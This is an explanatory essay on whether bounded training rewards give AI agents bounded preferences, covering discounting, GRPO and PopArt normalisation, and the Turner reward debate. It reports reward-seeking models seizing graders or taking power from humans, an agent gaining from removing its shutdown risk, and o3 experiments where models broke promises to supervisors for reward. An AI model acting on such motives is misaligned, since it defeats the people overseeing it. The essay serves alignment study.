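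The solution is to use the whole range of happiness to separate the best action from one that is almost as good. Harvests that are more likely after the best action than after the slightly worse one should give a happiness of 1, and all others should give 0. V is therefore a single step. As the forager's perception improves, the step moves to the average harvest from the best available action.

That average changes with circumstances, and the step must move with it. In one of Rayo and Becker's examples, good or bad conditions carry over from one period to the next, so the best benchmark is the previous harvest, and the forager is happy only when it does better than last time. In another, conditions affect everyone at once, so the benchmark is what others have gathered. A fixed benchmark would fail as conditions drifted, because every action would come to seem equally good or equally bad.

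In this model, a forager whose harvests grow from ten pieces of fruit to ten million is no happier on average than before, but at every stage still chooses the action with the highest average harvest. Limited happiness therefore doesn't require a point at which people stop wanting more. The forager still doesn't have unbounded utility, because they maximize average happiness, which is bounded. In the model, this also maximizes the average harvest, because every action involves the same amount of luck and actions differ only in their average result. But suppose the benchmark is 100 and the forager can have either 101 pieces for certain or an even chance of a million or nothing. The certain option gives an average happiness of 1 and the gamble 0.5, so the forager takes the 101 pieces, and no larger prize would change this.

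Surveys of income and happiness are weak evidence about whether preferences are bounded. Rayo and Becker cite several economists who argue that once people's basic needs are met, the happiness they report depends mainly on how their income compares with other people's, and hardly at all on its absolute level. Findings from more recent studies differ on how far happiness levels off as income rises. But someone may still prefer being rich even if it makes them no happier. Nor would it settle the question if happiness kept rising with income, because incomes cover only a finite range.

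### Clipping and rescaling in machines

The engineers who trained DQN, an early deep-learning agent, on many Atari games met a similar problem. The agent's reward was the increase in its score, but some games award points singly and others by the thousand, so the engineers clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that this made it easier to find one learning speed that worked for all the games, but left the agent unable to distinguish large rewards from small ones. Clipping still worked fairly well, which *Return-based Scaling* (2021) attributes to the design of many Atari games, where collecting as many rewards as possible, whatever their size, is a good strategy.

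A method called PopArt preserves the sizes of rewards by learning from them unclipped. It tracks the mean μ and spread σ of the values it is trying to predict, and has its neural network predict the normalised value n = (v − μ)/σ. The network therefore works with moderate numbers, and the agent can recover the real value v as σn + μ. When larger rewards change μ and σ, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer at the same time so that the recovered values stay the same. For example, with μ = 10 and σ = 5, the network represents a value of 15 as 1. If μ becomes 1,000,000 and σ becomes 500,000, the adjusted network represents it as about −1.99997, and the recovered value is still 15.

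PopArt also avoids the trouble with gambles. It only shifts and stretches values, so averaging the normalised values and converting the result back gives exactly the average of the original values. Some later Atari agents instead compress large values with a squashing function, which does not preserve averages, and train the network to predict the compressed numbers. If that function were a square root, a 1% chance of 1,000,000 would average 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, which converts back to 100, although the gamble's true average is 10,000. Like the logarithmic agent, such an agent is averse to risk but has no ceiling on its utility.

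Agents behave differently when rewards are rescaled instead of clipped. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), which tested PopArt on 57 Atari games, reports that in Time Pilot the agent learned to shoot down a mothership quickly, which earned many points and took it to the next level. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) describes single agents trained to play all 57 games. With unclipped rewards, the agent with PopArt reached a median score of 101% of human performance, while one without it stayed close to 0%. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), multiplying every reward in a simple game by 1,000 reduced an ordinary agent's score from 0.99 to about 0.002, but an agent with PopArt still scored 0.996. Both agents failed when the researchers divided the rewards by 1,000.

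Training for language models often rescales rewards too, but doesn't keep the information needed to recover the original rewards. *MemCalib* (2026) describes a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model gives several answers to the same prompt. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), three of five answers to a maths problem are right and earn 1, and two are wrong and earn 0. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so training pushes the model towards the right answers with a strength of 0.82 and away from the wrong ones with a strength of 1.22. Rewards of 0 and 100 would have given practically the same strengths.

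Dividing by the spread also removes the size of the differences. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 become about the same as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, although the first set reflects much larger differences in quality. According to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), when there are only two answers, the result shows only which one did better. Both papers omit the division in their own training for this or related reasons.

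The normalised reward can also exceed the limit on the original reward. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a version of GRPO that pools up to 200 steps from several attempts at a task. If 199 steps earn the same reward and one earns slightly more, that step's normalised reward is about 14, however small the difference. The paper reports measured values of 5 to 9 in practice. Such large values can come from noise, since dividing by a small spread makes the updates less reliable, as *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows. PopArt stores μ and σ so that the agent can convert its predictions back to the original scale, whereas GRPO uses each group's average and spread only to compute an update. GRPO's normalised rewards compare answers to one prompt and do not indicate how large an outcome must be before more of it stops mattering.

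### Memory, noise and goals that can be reached

Relative coding has the same weakness in brains, because it loses absolute size unless memory keeps it. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* includes a model of human choice called range normalisation, which replaces a reward r with

(r − min)/(max − min),

where min and max are the smallest and largest rewards in the context. A reward of 15 where rewards run from 10 to 20 becomes 0.5, and so does a reward of 1,500,000 where they run from one million to two million. Someone who remembered only the result would value the two equally. The monkeys in the 2005 experiment had the missing information, since their neurons' responses to the images reflected the average amount of juice. But the experiment didn't test whether their brains later combined it with the response to the juice to recover the absolute amount.

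Noise limits this recovery even when memory is perfect. Suppose the brain can read the response in the tanh example only to within 0.01. With m = 10 and k = 5, a response of 0.76 gives the value 15 to within about 0.12. With m = 1,000,000 and k = 500,000, the same response gives 1,500,000 to within about 12,000. The relative error is about 0.8% in both cases, so a brain that stretched its scale could keep the same proportional accuracy as values grew, but it could no longer detect small differences between them. The problem is worse for outcomes far outside the expected range. On the smaller scale, every value above about 23 gives a response within 0.01 of the ceiling, so the brain could not distinguish 24 from 1,500,000 until its scale had changed.

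A different objection draws on Juechems and Summerfield's *Where does value come from?*, which argues that nothing in nature hands an animal a reward the way a video game awards points. It proposes that animals try to reduce the distance between their present state and a desired one, such as being neither hungry nor thirsty, and that people also form goals of this kind for money, health or moral worth. A thirsty animal's reward is then the reduction in its thirst, and more water brings no benefit once it has drunk enough. If all human goals were fixed targets like this, there would be a best possible state, and utility would have a ceiling however well the brain could represent larger quantities.

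However, Juechems and Summerfield also suggest that people form new targets as they learn, and a target can be impossible to reach, such as saving everyone who could be saved. A limited signal that adapts to its context is compatible with both reachable and unreachable goals. A brain whose neurons have a maximum firing rate could therefore have unbounded preferences, but this doesn't establish that anyone has them. According to Nathaniel Daw, a Princeton neuroscientist whom Mesa interviewed, it is still unclear how the brain determines the value of a reward.

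## What a reward limit implies for an agent that does pursue reward

Suppose an agent wants reward for its own sake. Training need not produce such an agent, because reward can shape an agent without becoming its goal. But this is the most favourable case for inferring bounded preferences from bounded rewards, since the agent's utility function is its return. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, whether that utility is bounded depends on how the agent adds up the rewards.

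### Adding rewards with and without a discount

The usual method, geometric discounting, multiplies a reward that is t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The best possible future pays the full reward of 1 at every step for ever, and its return is

S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Multiplying S by γ gives the same series without its first term, so γS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the maximum is 100. No outcome is worth more than 100 to this agent, so in this case the limit on each reward, together with the discount, does bound its preferences.

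A stream of n full rewards is worth (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 this equals 100 × (1 − e^(−n/99.5)). This is the bounded function 1 − e^(−n/k) multiplied by 100, with n counting steps instead of lives and a saturation scale k of about 100 steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) measures an agent's foresight by its effective horizon, the number of steps that contain all but a chosen small fraction of the total weight. For this agent, the first 459 steps contain all but 1% of the weight, so it would prefer one full reward now to an endless stream of them starting 459 steps from now.

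Without a discount, n full rewards are worth n, and the total can grow without limit, as *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out.

Suppose an agent can choose between a guaranteed 1,000 steps of full reward and a 1% chance of 1,000,000 such steps, with no reward otherwise. The table gives the expected return of each option for several discount factors.

| Discount factor | Highest possible return | 1,000 steps for certain | 1% chance of 1,000,000 steps | Choice |
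|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 1 | the certain steps |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 952 | 100 | the certain steps |
| 0.99999 | 100,000 | 995 | 1,000 | the gamble, narrowly |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 999.5 | 6,321 | the gamble |
| none | no limit | 1,000 | 10,000 | the gamble |

The agent with γ = 0.99 would choose the longer stream only if the chance of getting it were better than 99.99%, even if that stream were endless. The agent with γ = 0.999999 also has bounded utility, but its ceiling is too high to affect this choice. The ceiling does affect the choice when the certain option is larger. Offered 10,051 steps for certain, this agent declines a 1% chance of even an endless stream, whereas the agent with no discount accepts a 1% chance of any stream longer than 1,005,100 steps.

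Bowling and colleagues' theorem, which derives rewards from preferences, makes the same separation. They assume finitely many observations and actions, so the rewards always have a maximum. The discount factor also comes from the agent's preferences and can be as high as 1. An agent whose discount factor is always 1 is indifferent to which of two histories an extra event delays, even if it greatly prefers one of them. If it can keep repeating an event with a positive reward, its utility has no upper bound.

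Two endless streams of reward can both have infinite totals, so their totals can't rank them. Bowling and colleagues therefore compare expected totals after n steps, and prefer the course of action whose expected total is higher from some n onwards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that weaker conditions on preferences allow the multiplier on later rewards to be any positive number, including one above 1. With a multiplier of 1.01 per step, a thousand successive rewards of 1 are worth about 2.1 million.

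### Other ways to keep the total finite

Fixing the length of an episode limits total reward without a discount. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) tests agents this way because discounting gives the least weight to the later steps, when an agent has probably learned the most. If an episode lasts m steps, the total cannot exceed m. This assumes the agent does not care what happens after step m. In the choice above, such an agent takes the certain 1,000 steps if m is 1,000 and gambles if m is 1,000,000. At m = 100,000, the options are equal.

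This works only if the end of the episode is fixed. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) describes an agent that always looks two steps ahead. It moves right, planning to move up at the next step for a reward of 2/3. At the next step, its window has moved forward too, and it again prefers to go right first. It never moves up or earns anything. The agent never considers more than two steps of reward, but its preferences keep changing, so no single utility function describes it over time.

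Another method is to average the rewards. Over a fixed number of steps, this only rescales the total. Over an endless future, the average still lies between 0 and 1, so an agent that maximises its expected value has bounded preferences, but it cares only about the long run. A thousand rewarded steps followed by nothing forever average zero, as do a million, so the agent is indifferent between the two options in the table. It would also give up a million steps of full reward for a slightly higher rate of reward forever after. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* mentions a refinement that breaks ties between policies with the same long-run average by comparing their total rewards over an initial stretch.

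Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, wanted a test of intelligence whose result did not depend on the choice of discount factor γ. They observed that geometric discounting both keeps the total reward finite and sets how much sooner rewards count relative to later ones. They replaced it with a requirement that the environment's total reward never exceed 1. The agent adds up the rewards it receives and needs no time preference of its own, because one is already built into the environment's rewards.

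This condition guarantees bounded utility but doesn't determine which gambles the agent will take. Suppose the agent can choose between a thousand steps for certain and a 1% chance of a million steps. If the rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a thousand steps and a million steps are both worth almost exactly 1, so the agent takes the thousand. If each of the million steps instead gives a reward of one millionth, the certain option is worth 0.001 and the gamble 0.01, so the agent gambles.

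Legg and Hutter considered the objection that a universe need not keep rewards within such a limit. They replied that a universe contains no rewards until some goal system interprets its state, so the limit belongs to that system. This is a good answer for a designer who controls the goal system, though *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* adds that in practice nobody can tell whether an arbitrary program stays within the limit.

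A finite total also doesn't ensure sensible behaviour. In an example from *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, an agent receives a single reward the first time it takes a certain action, and the reward is (k − 1)/k if it does so at step k. Acting at step 10 earns 0.9, and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. The total never reaches 1, so the environment satisfies Legg and Hutter's condition. But an agent that doesn't discount future reward always gains by waiting one more step, and if it always waits, it earns nothing. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 acts at step 10 or step 11, which it values equally.

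A finite expected total can also come from the agent's circumstances instead of its preferences. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* notes that discounting suits problems in which the system may stop at any point with some probability. Suppose an agent doesn't discount at all but has a 1% chance of being switched off after each reward. It expects 100 rewards, which is also the ceiling for γ = 0.99. Halving the risk would raise its expected total to 200, and cutting the risk to one in a million would raise it to a million. An agent that discounts at γ = 0.99 by preference could never get a discounted total above 100, however safe it became. The two agents may behave alike while the risk stays fixed, but the one that doesn't discount has far more to gain from removing the risk.

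### Why the discount in training need not be the agent's own

Many training algorithms contain a discount factor, γ, but an agent that came to want reward would not necessarily discount it at the same rate. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that basic policy-gradient training, a standard form of reinforcement learning, strengthens each action in proportion to the discounted sum of the rewards from that point on. The discount factor therefore sets how much credit an action receives for later rewards. Designers may choose it for convenience, since it makes the sums finite and the mathematics simple. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* says it is hard to justify for many realistic problems, in which a later success matters as much as an early one.

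An agent that pursues reward could have learned to value any of several reward totals. Redwood Research distinguishes AIs that seek the return on their current action from AIs that seek reward over the whole episode. An AI that seeks the return on its current action would discount later rewards by γ, the discount factor used in training. But language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode. If there is no discount within the episode, the return on every action equals that reward. Both kinds of AI then behave identically, so this training gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

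Training can also leave open how an agent values reward over longer stretches of time. Suppose every choice in training is between an answer that earns 1 and an answer that earns 0, and the grade arrives at the same moment either way. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 picks the answer that earns 1, and so does an agent with no discount. If nothing the agent does in one episode affects the next, an agent that also wants reward in all later episodes picks it too. These agents would value a million steps of reward differently, but no choice in training depends on that difference.

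The length of an episode also depends partly on what the agent believes. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which need not correspond to one conversation. An AI that expects a grade as soon as it finishes a small task has little time to do anything else first. An AI that regards its whole deployment as one episode has much longer to act, and if it expects a separate reward at each step, its possible total reward is also much larger.

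### From rewards to lives and resources

A reward-seeker has preferences about the rest of the world only because the world affects its reward. The value it places on an outcome x is the return it expects if x happens:

U(x) = the sum of P(g given x) × g over all possible returns g.

The agent with γ = 0.99 has bounded utility over lives, money and everything else, whatever it believes, because an average of numbers that never exceed 100 cannot exceed 100. Its beliefs determine how it treats particular amounts of each.

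With the same maximum reward, an agent can have different preferences over outcomes, depending on how it believes reward is assigned. Suppose an agent expects a single grade between 0 and 1 for its plan and must choose between a plan that saves a billion lives and one that saves a trillion. If it believes the grader gives 1 to any plan that saves at least a million, it is indifferent. If it believes the grade is the number of lives saved divided by a trillion, up to a maximum of 1, it values each life equally up to a trillion. It would then prefer a 1% chance of saving a trillion people (an expected grade of 0.01) to saving a billion for certain (a grade of 0.001). If it believes the grader rewards brevity, it picks the shorter plan.

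Resources work the same way. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 receives full reward for as long as it can pay to keep running, at a cost of c dollars a step. Then w dollars buy w/c steps, which are worth 100 × (1 − e^(−w/(99.5c))) to the agent. If a step costs one dollar, the value of money saturates on a scale of about $100. If a step costs a billion dollars, the scale is about $100 billion, although neither the rewards nor the discount has changed. With no discount, the value of money would rise linearly without limit. If money had no effect on its reward, the agent would not care about money at all.

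Other people's promises can also change these preferences. Redwood Research asks whether reward-seekers would respond to distant incentives, such as an offer to reinforce their present actions long afterwards. Developers control the reward in training fairly tightly, but they cannot stop someone else from making such an offer. Its effect on an agent depends on how much the agent discounts future reward. An agent with γ = 0.99 would give up almost nothing for rewards that far away, while an agent with no discount might give up everything else it expects for a small chance of a sufficiently long stream of reward.

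Bounded utility doesn't guarantee modest behaviour, because an agent can take drastic action for a small increase in the probability of a limited reward. An agent that cares only about its grade would prefer to seize control of the grader if doing so raised its chance of a grade of 1 from 99% to 99.9%. Harm to other people counts against this only if it lowers the expected grade. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that reward-seekers often take few resources to satisfy, which leaves room for deals with them, but that a sufficiently capable one might still take power from humans as the most reliable way to secure its reward.

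### Evidence on whether current models seek reward

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader changes its behavior. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents so that the first would believe that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the second would believe the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. With an early version of OpenAI's o3 model, the first copy broke the promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. With a version from late in the same training run, which included no safety training, the first copy broke it 87% of the time and the second 9%. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a late version of o3 also followed hints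 about reward that conflicted with direct instructions more often than an early version or the released model did.

This is good evidence that beliefs about reward can control a model's choices, at least in some settings. It is weaker evidence that any model wants reward for its own sake, because a model might seek a high grade to protect some other goal, and neither work could separate the two motives. The o3 experiments varied what would earn a reward, but not how many rewards were available or for how long, so they do not show whether a reward-seeking model would discount later rewards.

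## Why the limit on a training reward does not settle what the trained agent values

An agent that does not want reward for its own sake has no reason to maximise its return. A cap on each reward, a discount or a fixed episode length therefore does not bound its preferences. Its preferences depend on what it learned in training, and reward influences them only by changing the agent.

### Reward as the size of an update

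Consider a very small agent that can only choose between a sure option and a gamble. It stores one number, z, and takes the gamble with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At z = 0 this probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as z grows. In basic policy-gradient training, the agent makes a choice and receives a reward r, and the software then changes z to make the same choice more likely. If the agent took the gamble, the change is

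Δz = η × r × (1 − p),

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that the developer sets. With η = 0.5 and r = 1, one rewarded gamble moves z from 0 to 0.25 and raises the chance of gambling next time from 50% to about 56%. A reward of 0 leaves z as it was.

The reward enters this formula only as a multiplier. A reward of 100 with a learning rate of 0.005 would have changed z by the same amount, so you can't tell from the finished agent whether the maximum reward was 1 or 100. The limit on r doesn't limit z, which keeps rising, though more and more slowly, as long as gambles earn 1. After training, the agent will keep choosing according to z even if the developer switches the grader off.

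A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and each update changes many of them. An update therefore also affects what the model does in situations similar to the one where it earned the reward. Its behaviour in a situation very different from those in training depends on which similarities to the training situations affect its output.

Some agents also compare plans before acting. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains in *Reward Function Design* that such an agent judges a new plan by its learned estimate of future reward, because the actual reward arrives only after it carries out the plan. His example is a person who refuses an addictive drug. The brain's reward system would respond strongly to the drug, but the person considers the plan of taking it, dislikes the prospect of addiction and declines. Some people who are already addicted take medicines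 such as naltrexone, in effect editing their own reward function to agree with what they value.

### Turner's argument and its critics

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), a much-discussed essay, used this view of reward to predict that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning would not come to value reward as their main goal. It also concluded from this view that reward is not a kind of utility function, because a utility function describes how good outcomes are, while a reward changes the agent that receives it.

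In one of the essay's examples, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. At those moments the AI's network is processing the trash and the can, so the updates strengthen routines for recognising trash and putting it away. Turner argued that even if the AI later worked out that the button causes the updates, it would have no reason to seize it, because pressing the button would only train the AI to press it more, and less trash would end up in the can.

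Turner answered the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training equally favours reaching the goal, reaching red things and obtaining reward. Similarly, evolution selected for the spread of genes without producing animals whose aim is to spread their genes.

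Other researchers disputed the prediction in the comments. Paul Christiano argued that an agent that understands the world well will earn more by aiming for reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should gradually favour agents that aim for reward. Lukas Finnveden added that this is most plausible when reward always differs slightly from the task. For instance, a model trained on human ratings can almost always do a little better by considering what the rater will like. Daniel Filan wrote a story, which Turner approved, of how an agent might resist this pressure. The agent learns to be honest early on, later notices that deceiving people would earn reward, and avoids doing so because it doesn't want training to make it deceptive. Filan doubted the story, since training also rewards trying new things in case they work.

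Another technical objection, from a comment in the later forum thread *When is reward ever the optimization target*, is that a training algorithm with no model of its environment can still produce a network that has one and uses it to maximise reward. The comment's example is a network that changes its choice after five failures in a row, because it needs that much evidence to infer that the environment has switched. Evan Hubinger and Chris van Merwijk agreed that training on a reward need not produce an agent that pursues it, but objected that their 2019 paper on learned optimisation had already made this clear.

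The dispute has since narrowed. In 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment. The original essay had also left aside language models, which are trained on human text that discusses reward before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward can therefore occur from the start of reinforcement learning, which can strengthen them. Turner has accepted that this makes reward-seeking more likely than he once believed, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce an agent that reliably prefers reward to completing its task. The o3 experiments by Højmark and colleagues now provide some evidence on the question, since the model's growing tendency to side with the grader also appeared in neutral matters of coding style.

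Bounded rewards do not imply bounded preferences, whichever side is right about whether trained agents come to want reward. If an agent does come to want reward, its preferences depend on how it adds up rewards and what it believes earns them. If it comes to want something else, the maximum reward need not correspond to anything it wants.

### A reward of 0 or 1 can teach an unbounded rule

Suppose a developer trains an agent on pairs of rescue plans. The grader gives 1 if the agent picks the plan with the higher expected number of lives saved, and 0 otherwise. To score 1 every time, the agent must choose as if it were maximizing the expected value of the utility function u(n) = n, where n is the number of lives saved. That function has no upper bound, even though the reward never exceeds 1.

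The developer could use a different grader with the same two grades. This one gives 1 if the agent picks the plan with the higher expected value of 1 − e^(−n/k), with k set at 1,000 lives. The table shows each grader's grade for taking the gamble.

| Lives saved for certain | Gamble | Grade under u(n) = n | Grade under 1 − e^(−n/1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% chance of 300 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 50% chance of 3,000 | 1 | 0 |
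| 1 million | 50% chance of 1 billion | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the bounded function assigns 0.095 to the certain rescue and 0.130 to the gamble, so the graders agree. In the second row it assigns them 0.632 and 0.475, and the graders disagree in that row and every later one. Someone who knew only that every reward was 0 or 1 could not tell which grader the developer had used, or whether its rule was bounded.

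The limit doesn't affect the rule because the grade applies to the choice, not the outcome. A pupil gets one mark for correctly adding 3 and 4 and one mark for correctly adding 3 million and 4 million, and the mark scheme doesn't limit the size of the numbers the pupil learns to add. The same would be true with partial marks. For example, the grade could be the expected number of lives saved by the chosen plan, divided by the expected number for the best available plan. This grade would never exceed 1, and it would equal 1 only if the agent chose a plan that saved as many lives on average as possible. Even a reward-seeker, whose utility is bounded, would choose the plan that saves more lives on average if it believed the first grader was scoring it.

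The bounded grader has a practical use. Forethought's proposal *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to have the CARA utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw) over money, so that a misaligned AI would prefer a modest, reliable payment to a risky attempt to seize power. It lists ease of grading as one advantage, since a developer can calculate which of two gambles has the higher expected utility.

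### When the ceiling on a reward does carry over

A bounded reward is stronger evidence of bounded preferences when the reward depends on the outcome of the agent's choice. Suppose the developer runs the gamble the agent chose, counts the number of lives saved, n, and gives a reward f(n). Training then favours the choices with the highest average f(n), which are the choices an agent with utility function f would make. If f(n) is 1 − e^(−n/k) and training includes outcomes many times larger than k, training pushes the agent to turn down long shots at saving huge numbers of lives. The agent's preferences can then become bounded as well.

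But a reward can also stay at or below 1 without flattening. If no training example involves more than a million lives, a reward of f(n) = n/1,000,000 for n lives never exceeds 1, yet it rewards every additional life equally. It is bounded only because the examples stop at a million. Training on it gives the agent no reason to value the second million lives any less than the first. To predict what the agent will learn, we would need to know how the reward changes with the size of the outcome, and over what range.

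Forethought also proposes a training method in which the developer pays the AI money according to the reward it earns. This shows how one set of rewards can go with different preferences about money. Suppose that a reward r between 0 and 1 brings a payment of

w = −ln(1 − 0.9r)/0.01 dollars.

Substituting this into the CARA function with α = 0.01 gives a utility of exactly 0.9r, so an AI that maximises its average reward also maximises its average CARA utility. A reward of 0.5 earns the AI about $60, and a reward of 1 earns it about $230. The AI is therefore indifferent between a certain $60 and a coin toss that yields either $230 or nothing, even though the coin toss is worth $115 on average. If the developer paid $230 × r instead, the rewards would be unchanged, but the AI would be indifferent between the coin toss and a certain $115.

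### Two agents that differ by 50 cents

Even if a grader scores choices by an unbounded rule, the agent sees only a finite number of examples and may learn a different rule that fits them. The table compares an agent whose utility is u(w) = w, which values every dollar equally, to a CARA agent whose α is 0.000001 per dollar, which gives a saturation scale of 1/α, or $1 million. It shows the certain amount that each agent finds as good as an even chance of a prize or nothing.

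| Prize | Agent with u(w) = w | CARA agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $1,000 | $999.50 | 0.05% |
| $20,000 | $10,000 | $9,950 | 0.5% |
| $200,000 | $100,000 | $95,008 | 5% |
| $2 million | $1 million | $566,219 | 43% |
| $20 million | $10 million | $693,147 | 93% |

For a $2,000 prize, the two agents' valuations differ by 50 cents. If they are instead offered $1 million for certain or a 50% chance of $10 million, the agent with no ceiling takes the gamble, which is worth $5 million on average. The CARA agent values the certain million at 0.632 and the gamble at just under 0.5, so it takes the million, and would do so even if the gamble's prize were the whole world economy.

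Training on small gambles barely separates these agents. Suppose each training question offers a choice between an even chance of $2,000 and a guaranteed amount picked at random between $0 and $2,000. The agents choose differently only if the guaranteed amount falls between $999.50 and $1,000, which happens about once in 4,000 questions. If the amounts are always whole dollars, each agent can earn any grade the other can, because the agent with no ceiling is indifferent at exactly $1,000.

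A developer looking for the difference could ask about a guaranteed $999.75. The grader would give a full point for the right answer however close the two options were, so a model that could calculate precisely enough might learn the distinction. But no such question would reveal a utility function that is straight up to $10,000 and then flattens towards a ceiling of $20,000, because an agent with this function makes the same choices as the agent with no ceiling whenever all the amounts are below $10,000. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two utility functions when both lead to the same set of best policies on every training distribution. It shows that if the functions differ substantially elsewhere, many training methods may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in new situations.

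Testing at larger stakes than in training is a partial solution. Forethought suggests training AIs on prizes below $1,000 and testing them on prizes up to $100,000. This would reveal a lot about an AI with α = 0.01, whose utility is nearly flat above $500. It would reveal much less about the CARA agent in the table, which values an even chance of $100,000 at about $48,750, only 2.5% below the expected value of $50,000. As Forethought acknowledges, a huge gap would remain between $100,000 and a real opportunity to take over the world.

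### What could favour one rule over the other

When the rewards fit several goals equally well, other features of the training determine which one the agent learns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small networks to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross, for a reward of 1. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, many of them new to it, and recorded which it reached first. The reward fit a liking for crosses and a liking for red things equally well, but the agents tended to follow shape more than colour. Agents that trained on a second object kept some of their attraction to features of the first, and when the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the result considerably. Giving each object a single score correctly predicted, in about 90% of cases, which of two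 objects an agent would reach more often. The experiments show that an ambiguous reward can still lead to fairly consistent goals, though they tested which things agents pursue, not how much of a thing they want.

Simplicity might favour the unbounded rule, because "multiply and compare" needs no saturation scale and small gambles provide almost no evidence about where to put one. But Forethought considers the CARA function only slightly more complex intuitively, and finds it hard to predict how AIs with the two kinds of preference would compare on formal measures of simplicity. A network may also store neither formula. If it treated all very long numbers as "huge", it would have an unintended ceiling.

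Simplicity can also favour a bounded rule if the training gambles are large enough for the rule's curvature to affect choices. An AI that learned 1 − e^(−0.01w) from bets of a few hundred dollars would learn its ceiling too. Forethought reports that in early experiments, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomical ones. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that training a model's general character can also produce risk aversion in unfamiliar settings.

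Pretraining on human text supplies both kinds of rule before any grader is involved. The text includes textbooks that calculate expected values and descriptions of people who buy insurance and turn down fair bets. If small gambles don't distinguish between the rules, a model may keep whichever it already followed more strongly. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) suggests that human patterns in the training data might explain why leading models grow more cautious as the stakes rise, but it also considers whether alignment training taught them this caution.

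An agent trained to refuse large gambles with money may or may not refuse them with lives. Suppose an agent values every life equally and believes that each additional $5,000 will save one more life, at any scale. If it is consistent and wants money only to save lives, it must value every dollar equally too. Training it to refuse large gambles with money would then have to change how it values lives, what it believes money can do, or how consistently it acts. Forethought makes the same argument about an AI that values paperclips. It expects the values to change, because false beliefs or irrationality would make the AI perform worse elsewhere in training. This is a conjecture, and a language model could remain inconsistent if none of its training tasks connected money with lives.

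The best argument that the first rescue grader would teach a rule without a ceiling is that a model can reason explicitly. A model that writes out its reasoning can multiply a trillion lives by 0.01 as easily as 300 lives by 0.5. If the updates strengthen its habit of making this calculation and acting on the result, the habit can apply to numbers far larger than any in training. However, a model that had learned a bounded formula could extend it just as easily, so the ability to reason does not by itself give a model a reason to accept one rule over the other. A model could also calculate the expected number of lives correctly and still refuse the gamble because other training had made it suspicious of extraordinary offers.

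### Agents rewarded for modest tasks

The best argument for still expecting bounded preferences is that most training concerns modest, local tasks. A coding agent earns its reward when a program passes its tests. It may most naturally learn to care whether that program works, and a goal that is either met or not met has a best outcome. Chess programs are far stronger than any human player, yet they only consider legal moves and have no goals beyond the game. Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer agents that stay within their assigned work, since an agent with wider ambitions could do a lot of damage with a customer's money or data. If useful agents need only narrow goals, developers may never have to teach them to care about outcomes on the scale of a trillion lives.

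This is a good reason to expect bounded concerns in narrow systems, but those concerns come from the tasks, not from the range of the reward. If the developer graded rescue plans with the same 0 and 1, the agent would have to learn to compare numbers of lives.

The argument is weaker for general-purpose models. The same model may repair a program for one user and advise another on pandemic policy, and it can care about finishing each job and also have a view on how many deaths a policy should risk. Training on many small jobs does not determine that view. People are also likely to give more capable AIs broader responsibilities, where choices about large outcomes come up more often.

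Long tasks may also teach agents to want resources. Forethought expects training to reinforce the pursuit of resources, because many tasks require them and almost any goal is easier with more of them. An agent might learn to want money only until its current job is finished, or it might learn that more is always better. If it has only managed budgets of a few thousand dollars, and each job could use all the money available, it would behave the same way in training whichever it had learned.

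## Humans who reason towards astronomical stakes

People also learn from bounded rewards, and almost all of their lessons come from small cases. Some have nevertheless reasoned about outcomes far larger than any they will ever see, and a few have concluded that the lives at stake in the distant future outweigh nearly everything else. People's feelings barely respond to large numbers, so stronger feelings don't explain this conclusion.

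### Paying to save birds

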